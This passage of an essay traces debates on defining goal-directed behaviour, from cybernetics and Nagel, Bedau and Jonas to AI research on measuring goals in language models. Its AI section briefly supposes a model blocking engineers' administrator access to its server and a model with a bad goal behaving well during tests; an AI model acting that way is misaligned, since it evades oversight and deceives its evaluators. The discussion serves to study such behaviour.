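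In those two cases, only gravity brings the bob back. So perhaps a goal-seeking system must have two independent *restoring* forces, as there are with the kidneys and the muscles. Bedau answers with a steel bob and a magnet underneath it. Gravity and magnetism now both pull the bob toward the bottom, but the magnet does not give the pendulum a goal.

Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated with each other excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the water in the blood and not to each other. This is the first version of the criterion to exclude a system that everyone wanted to count as goal-seeking.

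On another reading, the *disturbing* forces must be independent of the restoring ones. This rules out all the pendulums, because the pull back toward the bottom depends on how far the disturbance has pushed the bob. Unfortunately, it also rules out every goal-directed system in good working order, since persistence means that the restoring forces match the disturbing ones.

Nagel's later version tries to avoid this by ignoring any balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the governor of a steam engine, whose arms spread as the engine speeds up and cut the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any spread. The link between speed and spread therefore comes from how the machine is built, not from a law of nature that would hold without the machine. Bedau replies that the marble's balance also depends on structure,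 because the marble no longer rolls back if someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides.

Bedau's argument seems hasty because it doesn't consider a difference between the two cases. The arms of a disconnected governor can still take any position, whatever the engine does, but a shattered bowl leaves no restoring force that could vary on its own. Nagel could say that the governor connects two things that exist separately, whereas the bowl creates the restoring force. This distinction may not work for every equilibrium system.

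The last version, from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, requires that the causal connection between disturbance and restoration not be simple and direct. Bedau responds with a pendulum that meets this requirement but has no goal. It has a steel bob on a rubber band and hangs from the bob of another pendulum. A distant waterfall powers its electromagnet, and the temperature around it depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

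Bedau has shown that complexity is the wrong thing to look for, but none of these pendulums senses where its own bob is. Suppose an engineer adds a light beam that measures the bob's distance from the bottom, and a circuit that uses the measurement to control the electromagnet. The pendulum is now a servomechanism and seems about as goal-directed as a thermostat. Bedau says in a note that conclusions similar to his conclusions about behavior apply to tests based on internal structure, such as negative feedback. He doesn't argue for this there, although it is the point that matters most for the 1943 definition.

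### Interest and value

A defender of Nagel's marks, plasticity and persistence, could give up on a descriptive test and say that a system with both has a goal only if people take an interest in where it ends up. This would make goal-directedness observer-relative. Bedau objects that no system would then have been goal-directed before humans existed. He adds that people don't care about most of the goals that living things have, and that some forms of life may never be discovered. Someone can also care very much whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl without giving the marble a goal.

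These are good reasons not to make a woodpecker's goals depend on bird-watchers, but they are weaker against Taylor, whose complaint was about torpedoes. It isn't absurd to say that a torpedo's goals depend on the existence of navies.

Bedau proposes that equilibrium systems lack goals when their return to equilibrium has no value to anything. He imagines a creature whose sense of balance comes from an organ made of a marble and bowl, and people who place a marble and bowl on a surface to test how stable it is. In both cases the marble moves just as it would in an ordinary bowl, but it belongs to a goal-directed system because what it does is good for the creature or the people. Bedau denies that the creature's complexity makes the difference, because a complicated solar system can also contain a simple equilibrium system without any goal appearing.

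Bedau calls a behavior "good for" something if it promotes interests that the thing has regardless of what any third party thinks. Water is good for a plant in this sense. The vortex in a draining bathtub also needs water to continue, but the water isn't good for the vortex, because the vortex can't be better or worse off.

The proposal has considerable drawbacks, some of which Bedau acknowledges. It requires a theory of which things have interests, so it no longer defines goals in value-free terms. Bedau reasonably replies that whether a plant is healthy seems to be an ordinary factual question. But he also says his view is compatible with the theory that people project value onto the world. If that theory is true, goals are projections too, and the problem of the undiscovered forms of life returns.

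The value condition itself also has problems. A dog that chases cars plainly has a goal, though catching one would do nobody any good. A thermostat left running in an abandoned house benefits no one either. Bedau admits in another note that actual value isn't strictly necessary, because an appropriate person may only have believed or intended that the system would be of value. That covers the thermostat, but it also brings back the beliefs and desires that Taylor had wanted all along. It doesn't cover the dog, unless one says that chasing things is generally good for dogs.

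### Finding the feedback

If the pendulum with the light beam has a goal and the others don't, the difference presumably lies in its feedback. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, complained that Taylor, Scheffler and other critics had attacked the cyberneticists' behavioristic assumptions and their use of the word "teleological", but that both sides had accepted the concept of feedback more or less on intuition. It matters whether an observer can identify feedback from inputs and outputs alone, or only after dividing the system into parts.

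An added example suggests that inputs and outputs aren't enough. A device has a standard *r*, an output *y*, and a disturbance *d* that pushes on the output. It subtracts the output from the standard and amplifies the difference nine times, so

*y* = 9(*r* − *y*) + *d*, which gives *y* = 0.9*r* + 0.1*d*.

Another device, with no loop, multiplies *r* by 0.9 and has padding that absorbs nine tenths of the disturbance, so its output is also 0.9*r* + 0.1*d*. Leaving aside delays, no experiment on the inputs and outputs can distinguish the two devices. They differ inside, because only the device with the loop has a wire that carries *y* back. Cutting that wire makes its output jump to 9*r* + *d*.

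This is a problem for the 1943 paper, because it defined teleological behavior by negative feedback but also said that one could study such behavior without looking inside the object.

Looking inside raises its own difficulty, because someone has to decide what the parts are. Even the coffee can be described as a loop, in which excess heat causes heat loss and heat loss reduces the excess. Glanville (1982), in *Inside every white box there are two black boxes trying to get out*, goes further, arguing that which part of a loop is the controller depends on one's point of view. A thermostat controls the heating, but the room's temperature makes the thermostat switch, so the heating partly controls the thermostat.

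Glanville is right that causes run both ways around the loop, but the parts aren't interchangeable. Turning the dial changes the temperature at which the room settles, while installing a bigger furnace leaves that temperature roughly the same and doesn't move the dial. An experimenter can find this asymmetry without favoring either part in advance.

Scheffler raised a difficulty about multiple goals that resembles Taylor's point about the torpedo's many results. Behavior that is plastic with respect to one end is usually plastic with respect to others. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees also keeps a brass rod on the mantelpiece at a constant length, whatever the starting temperature or the weather, though nobody thinks the thermostat is there to regulate the rod.

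The psychologist William Powers (1978) argues in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* that control systems control what they *sense* and oppose disturbances to it. If someone packs the rod in ice, the rod shrinks and the thermostat does nothing. If someone holds a match to the sensor, the heating stays off while the room and the rod both get cold. So the thermostat controls the temperature at its sensor, and this keeps the rest of the room warm only because the room is usually at about the same temperature as the sensor.

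The match also suggests a way to separate the thermostat from the marble. A thermostat's sensor can misread the room's temperature, and the thermostat will then act on the wrong reading. Similarly, holding up the float in an empty toilet tank keeps the tank from filling. A marble has no part that registers its position, so it cannot be made to roll as though it were somewhere else. A descriptive test could therefore require a part that registers some quantity, a standard for that quantity, and an output, driven by the difference between the reading and the standard, that brings the quantity toward the standard. Thermostats would pass this test, but marbles and coffee would not.

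This looks like a workable answer to the equilibrium problem, but it uses the functional method, which Rosenblueth and Wiener had hoped to avoid. It also requires so little of a goal-seeking system that anyone who accepts it has to say that toilets have goals.

### Serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas would not have accepted that conclusion even about a torpedo. In essays from the early 1950s onward, he distinguished *serving* a purpose from *having* one. A thermostat serves the purpose of whoever wants a warm house, but it has none of its own.

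As Nahas (2025) recounts in *Organisms as Agents*, Jonas asked where the purpose is when a pilot steers a ship. The obvious answer is in the pilot, with the ship only a means. If a servomechanism replaces the pilot, the cyberneticist has to say that the purpose is spread over the whole assembly of receptor, effector and the coupling between them. By the same reasoning, the human pilot and the ship would merge into one purposive thing, which Jonas thought plainly false. He also did not think the pilot's purpose was the feedback between eye and hand, because keeping a steady course is a means to something else. A pilot who merely follows orders does resemble a servomechanism, but then the purpose belongs to the commander, whom one still has to explain.

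Jonas stopped this regress at what he called ultimate concerns, which he grounded in metabolism. A stone goes on existing if nothing happens to it, but an organism falls apart unless it keeps taking in matter and energy, so its continued existence is at stake in what it does. This also explains the difference between a patient with purpose tremor and a badly damped machine. The patient's swinging hand fails at something the patient wants, whereas Jonas thought the machine fails only by someone else's standard.

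Surfing Complexity's *Henry Yin on what the cyberneticists got wrong* (2022) describes the usual engineering diagram, in which a human operator supplies the set point from outside, as a driver does with cruise control. Yin argues that the early cyberneticists stayed too close to such applications for their models to fit organisms directly. The best cybernetic answer is to accept this and place the standards inside the system. One loop controls the rudder, a higher loop holds the course by setting the standard for the rudder, and a third loop sets the course needed to reach harbor. At the top are quantities such as body temperature, which the organism must keep within limits to stay alive. Every step is then a feedback loop, and the regress stops about where Jonas wanted it to.

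Jonas can reply that an organism's limits come from evolution and a machine's from an engineer, and that only the organism's limits matter to the thing that has them. But "matter to" is the phrase in dispute. If it means only that the system breaks down when it exceeds its limits, someone could build a machine like that. If it means that the system feels something, metabolism isn't enough to show that. Jonas appealed to experience. He thought that a disembodied observer would miss the meaning of metabolism, and that we recognize purpose in other living things because we know it in ourselves. That may be true, but relying on it means giving up on a test that doesn't depend on who applies it.

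Nahas takes up this criticism and argues that cybernetics lacks an agent. A purpose has to be somebody's, and we can't tell whose it is from a description of behavior that leaves open what kind of thing is behaving. He draws on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who contrasted stable equilibrium, in which a system has used up its potential for change, with the precarious "metastable" state that living things maintain. The coffee ends in a stable equilibrium, while an animal in the same room stays warm and can reorganize itself when conditions change. Simondon thought that homeostasis was only a means for organisms, and that they invent new structures and goals, while a machine just adjusts to its surroundings.

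That contrast is less sharp than Simondon made it. In the late 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that changed its own internal connections at random whenever one of its variables went out of bounds, until it reached a stable arrangement. But Ashby had chosen the bounds, so Nahas could still say that the machine served Ashby's purpose.

In Nahas's account, an agent is a system that pursues a way of life through many goal-directed activities that fit together over its life cycle. Artifacts get their functions from what they contribute to agents' goals, so he thinks cybernetics got the order of explanation backwards when it used machines to explain organisms. His account improves on Jonas's in one respect, because people sometimes starve themselves for a cause, which fits more easily into a way of life than into a drive to survive. It also gives a reason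 to attribute the thermostat's goal to the householder. But it isn't much use as a test for goal-seeking, because "pursues" already implies purpose. Anyone who doubts that an amoeba has goals will also doubt that it pursues a way of life.

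## The same dispute in definitions of goals for AI systems

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give an example of a goal that safety researchers would like to detect before it does harm. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, stops engineers from getting administrator access to the server that holds it. This may never happen again if it was a fluke, but if the model has the goal of keeping the engineers out, it will probably try another method once they block the first. Any test for such goals assumes some standard for what counts as having one.

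The researchers also face a version of the problem Taylor raised with his pursuing car. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that a model with a bad goal might behave well in a test because behaving well serves that goal.

In 1960 Wiener warned that if people can't easily interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. His warning is about which purpose a machine is given, so someone could accept it and still agree with Taylor that the purpose belongs to the people rather than to the machine.

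### Moving toward a target

In 2020 Alex Flint proposed a definition based only on how a system moves. An optimizing system tends to move from any of a large set of configurations, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, and it keeps doing so when something disturbs it. A building crew together with its materials is an example, since the crew will rebuild a wall that someone knocks down. A satellite is not, because if something pushes it into a new orbit, it stays there.

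These criteria are Nagel's plasticity and persistence again, so a ball in a valley meets them. One can accept this and say that optimization comes in degrees. If a robot stands by to lift the ball over any barrier, the ball will reach the bottom despite many more kinds of disturbance than it would alone. But a safety researcher will still want to know what the robot has that the valley lacks.

One answer is that the robot is easy to redirect. Changing a few memory cells could make it carry the ball somewhere else, whereas redirecting a ball in a valley means reshaping the valley. A thermostat with a dial differs from a marble in the same way. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that it isn't clear how to use this property to find which part of a system makes the decisions, since changing almost any part changes the outcome.

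The definition also lets the observer choose what counts as a configuration. Someone could describe a simple program using a thousand extra variables that it always resets to zero. The basin of attraction would then be far larger than the target set, so the program would look like a powerful optimizer.

### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what the system observes. They contrast a firm with a rock. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

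Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, these numbers swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change should go left. They also swap if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. A mouse that merely has a habit of turning right will go right in every case.

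Kenton and colleagues' test answers the triviality objection well. The stopped clock and the weighted roulette wheel both fail it, because neither would do anything different if its stopping had different effects. The test is also harder than Holt's, which a simple reflex can pass. To pass Kenton and colleagues' test, Holt's water animal would have to change its reflex if the reflex no longer got it to the lamp.

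A thermostat fails this harder test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would work that way, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it together as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get more reward, because the training process adapts but the finished policy generally doesn't. Taylor would have welcomed this view, since it places much of a torpedo's purpose in the process of designing and building it.

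The case of a language model is less clear. If someone tells a model that two buttons have swapped functions, it may well press the other button without retraining. One can say that the model adapted, or that it applied a fixed policy to a new input.

The test has a practical use. To stop recommendation systems from manipulating people, some researchers had proposed rewarding the systems for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for real clicks. Kenton and colleagues noticed that engineers usually build such a model from past data about users. If recommended content changed people's opinions differently, the data would change, which would change the predictions and then the system's policy. The system could therefore still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

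In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that whether the method finds an agent depends on how one draws the causal model. In the mouse example, it finds one only if the diagram has separate variables for mechanisms, such as the rule that governs where the cheese is, although the mouse is the same either way. This seems to me a problem with the diagrams more than with the definition, because a diagram without those variables leaves out the experiment that would settle the matter.

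### Predicting behavior from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires. He held that we are justified in attributing these states to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. MacDermott and colleagues start from this idea and define a numerical measure of how much the attribution helps.

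They start with a candidate goal, which they write as a utility function *U* that says how good each outcome is. They then predict how something pursuing that goal would act at every level of competence, while assuming as little else as possible. For a single choice among *n* options, the predicted probability of option *d* is proportional to exp(*βU*(*d*)), where *U*(*d*) is the utility to expect from *d* and *β* stands for competence. At *β* = 0 the choice is random, and as *β* grows the best option becomes nearly certain. The score is

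max over *β* of the average of [log *p*(*d*) − log(1/*n*)],

where *p*(*d*) is the predicted probability and the average is over what the system actually does. It measures how much better the goal predicts the behavior than random guessing would.

In their example, a mouse can move toward some cheese or away from it, and getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. If the mouse moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. Using natural logarithms, the score is

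0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = 0.19.

The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

| Chance of moving toward the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets as high a score as one that always finds it, because *β* can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the mouse that avoids the cheese a negative score instead. Rosenblueth and Wiener had allowed for both cases in 1950 with their machines that seek or avoid light.

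The measure deals well with the stopped clock. If the clock was equally likely to break down at any minute, it scores zero for the goal of stopping at New Year, even if it did stop then. A system also scores zero for any goal it can't affect.

The weighted roulette wheel is more troublesome. MacDermott and colleagues admit that any system that always does the same thing in the same circumstances gets the top score for the goal of doing exactly that. They suggest measuring goals only over things other than the system's own actions. But suppose a gambler bets on the number where the weighted wheel always stops. The gambler's winnings are not an action of the wheel, yet the wheel still gets the top score for the goal of making the gambler win. With 37 pockets, that score is log 37, or about 3.6, five times the perfect mouse's score.

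I think the measure goes wrong by comparing goal-based predictions only with random guessing. Anyone who knows about the weight can predict the wheel perfectly without mentioning goals. An earlier method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, which MacDermott and colleagues describe, estimates how likely a system is to be an agent rather than "just a device". That is closer to the comparison needed for the wheel.

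MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a system's score depends heavily on the observer's choices. If the observer doesn't measure what the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. The score can also change if the observer records an outcome in more detail, or if the system faces different situations. In one experiment, they enlarged a goal region in the corner of a small grid from one square to four and computed the best policy each time. The score for the specified goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because doing well became easier and so was weaker evidence of trying. But when they used a neural network to find the goal that best fitted the policy, the score stayed between about 32 and 35, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked like one whose goal was only those squares.

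This is Taylor's problem of the torpedo's many results, and the numbers don't solve it. Blocking off the nearest squares would help, since a system whose goal was to reach any square in the region would go to another one. MacDermott and colleagues say their score measures the *evidence* a set of variables provides about goal-directedness. This interpretation is sensible, and it leaves open whether the goal itself depends on the observer.

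### The argument from frames

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that it does. They define agency roughly as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and they call the set of choices that one needs to make before attributing it a "reference frame". Their argument runs as follows:

1. A system has agency only if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to that goal.
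2. There are many plausible places to draw a boundary. A person's stick, for example, may or may not be part of the person.
3. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables one chooses, as Kenton and colleagues accept.
4. One can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal, so one needs a further principle to pick out the meaningful goals, and the choice of principle is arbitrary.
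5. Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes in behavior one decides to count.
6. So whether a system has agency depends on arbitrary choices.

The fourth premise matters most. Abel and colleagues support it with the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees. One could say that doing so is its goal. They also use a result from inverse reinforcement learning, a method of inferring a system's rewards from its behavior. If every outcome has a reward of zero, every action is equally good, so a reward of zero is consistent with any behavior.

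The best reply is that a choice can be necessary without being arbitrary. A reward of zero fits all behavior because it predicts none, which is a good reason to reject it. The broken thermostat's output stays the same however hot the room gets, so there is also a good reason not to treat it like a working one. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that one could choose frames by how well they predict and explain, though they think it is unclear which principles of this kind are defensible.

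The other premises seem weaker. Redrawing a boundary often just changes which system the question is about. Whether a man has a goal and whether a man plus his stick has one are different questions, and both can have objective answers. Two people who disagree about whether a fixed rule is "adaptive" may agree completely about what the rule does. Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection about boundaries and reply that their argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone.

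The comparison with physics gives Abel and colleagues only limited support. Velocity depends on the frame, but once someone picks a frame, the velocity is a fact, and exact rules convert it to other frames. They have no such rules yet, and they leave a precise definition of frames to later work. Their argument does show that "Does this system have a goal?" is often an incomplete question. For thermostats, reasonable ways of completing it give different answers, and there may be no further fact about which answer is right.

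Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion by criticizing the available tests. In one of their examples, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze that doesn't contain any. No route is better than any other, so searching looks the same as wandering. Taylor's example of knights seeking the Holy Grail raises the same problem. The mouse scores zero on the measure by MacDermott and colleagues, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is also the highest score available in that maze. An experimenter could get around this by putting cheese in some of the mazes, but couldn't do the same for the knights because nobody could provide a Grail.

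They also ask which goal the mouse has. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and we can always describe the goal more specifically. This is a real difficulty, but it's easy to exaggerate. We could get some evidence about the goal by offering the mouse bread. Some fine distinctions may have no answer, but a dog can definitely want food even if there is no fact about whether it wants a particular brand.

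They also don't think that looking inside a system helps, because different mechanisms can produce the same goal. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained a classifier to identify which task a network had learned from its weights, the numbers set by training. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence, as they partly concede, because the classifier may have been inadequate. It also used only the networks' weights, not their activity while they worked.

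Another argument is that goals are partly outside the system. An astronaut heading for the Evening Star is heading for Venus, whether or not she knows it. This seems right, but it makes the goal depend on the astronaut's surroundings, not on an observer.

Rajcic and Søgaard have a stronger argument when they say that anyone who follows Dennett must accept several goal descriptions as equally good if each predicts well in its own context. If so, a measurement based on his view shows how well a model fits a system but doesn't reveal an underlying goal. Identifying such a goal requires evidence about what produces the behavior. Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to observe how goal-directed behavior emerges in realistic simulations with many agents, but observers would still have to decide what counts as goal-directed.

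### Behavior and internals

None of this work seems to come directly from the dispute of 1943 and 1950. MacDermott and colleagues, Abel and colleagues, and Rajcic and Søgaard cite neither the original paper nor the later exchange. Kenton and colleagues list cybernetics among earlier views of agency, but cite later books by Ashby and Wiener for it. The parallels are still close, and the closest is with the two methods that Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguished. Behavioral tests of AI models correspond to the behavioristic method, and studies of the models' internals correspond to the functional method.

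Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, who don't cite the old papers either, used behavior alone. They wanted to separate a model's goal-directedness from its ability, since a model can fail at a task while doing its best. Their score is

(actual result − random result) ÷ (best result within its ability − random result).

Suppose, for illustration, that random choices produce a tower 15 centimeters high, the model builds a 17-centimeter tower, and a model with its abilities could have built an 18-centimeter one. The score is then (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

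In one task, models had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave noisy readings. Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's ability by separately asking it to work out the height of a single block. They then simulated how high its towers would be if it always measured blocks that carefully. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

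Most of the models, all of them now old, were not fully goal-directed. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but continued after measuring each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little.

This doesn't answer Taylor's question about which result is the goal, because the experimenters supplied the goal in their instructions. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may also have trained the models to finish quickly or keep their answers short. A model that stops measuring early might be slacking, or it might be efficiently pursuing one of those other aims.

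Arghal and colleagues combined both methods. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, find its way to a goal square on grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, with varying numbers of walls. It did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, which now had no use, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. They suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. We can't tell from its route alone whether it had a weak goal of collecting keys or just a habit.

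Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from the model's internal activity. They used it to reconstruct the model's "cognitive map" of the grid, a term they took from Tolman. The probe identified around 70 percent of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal close to its true position. On average, 57.9 percent of the model's wrong moves were right according to this map.

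This comes close to testing Taylor's belief-and-desire definition. A model that moves sensibly toward the place where it "believes" the goal to be is like a knight following a false rumor about the Grail. But some of the wrong moves must match the map by luck, because on an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead toward the goal. The map explained 88.4 percent of the wrong moves on the most open grids where the model made mistakes, but only 37.4 percent in mazes, as one would expect if luck played a large part.

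The model may also not use the map that the probe reads. To check this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. Doing this in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probe had read the map, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the grid appeared in the text or just before the model gave its move. Replacing that much is not very different from showing the model another grid. A better test would change only the goal's position on the map, as one might hold a match to a thermostat's sensor, and see whether the model walks to the wrong square.
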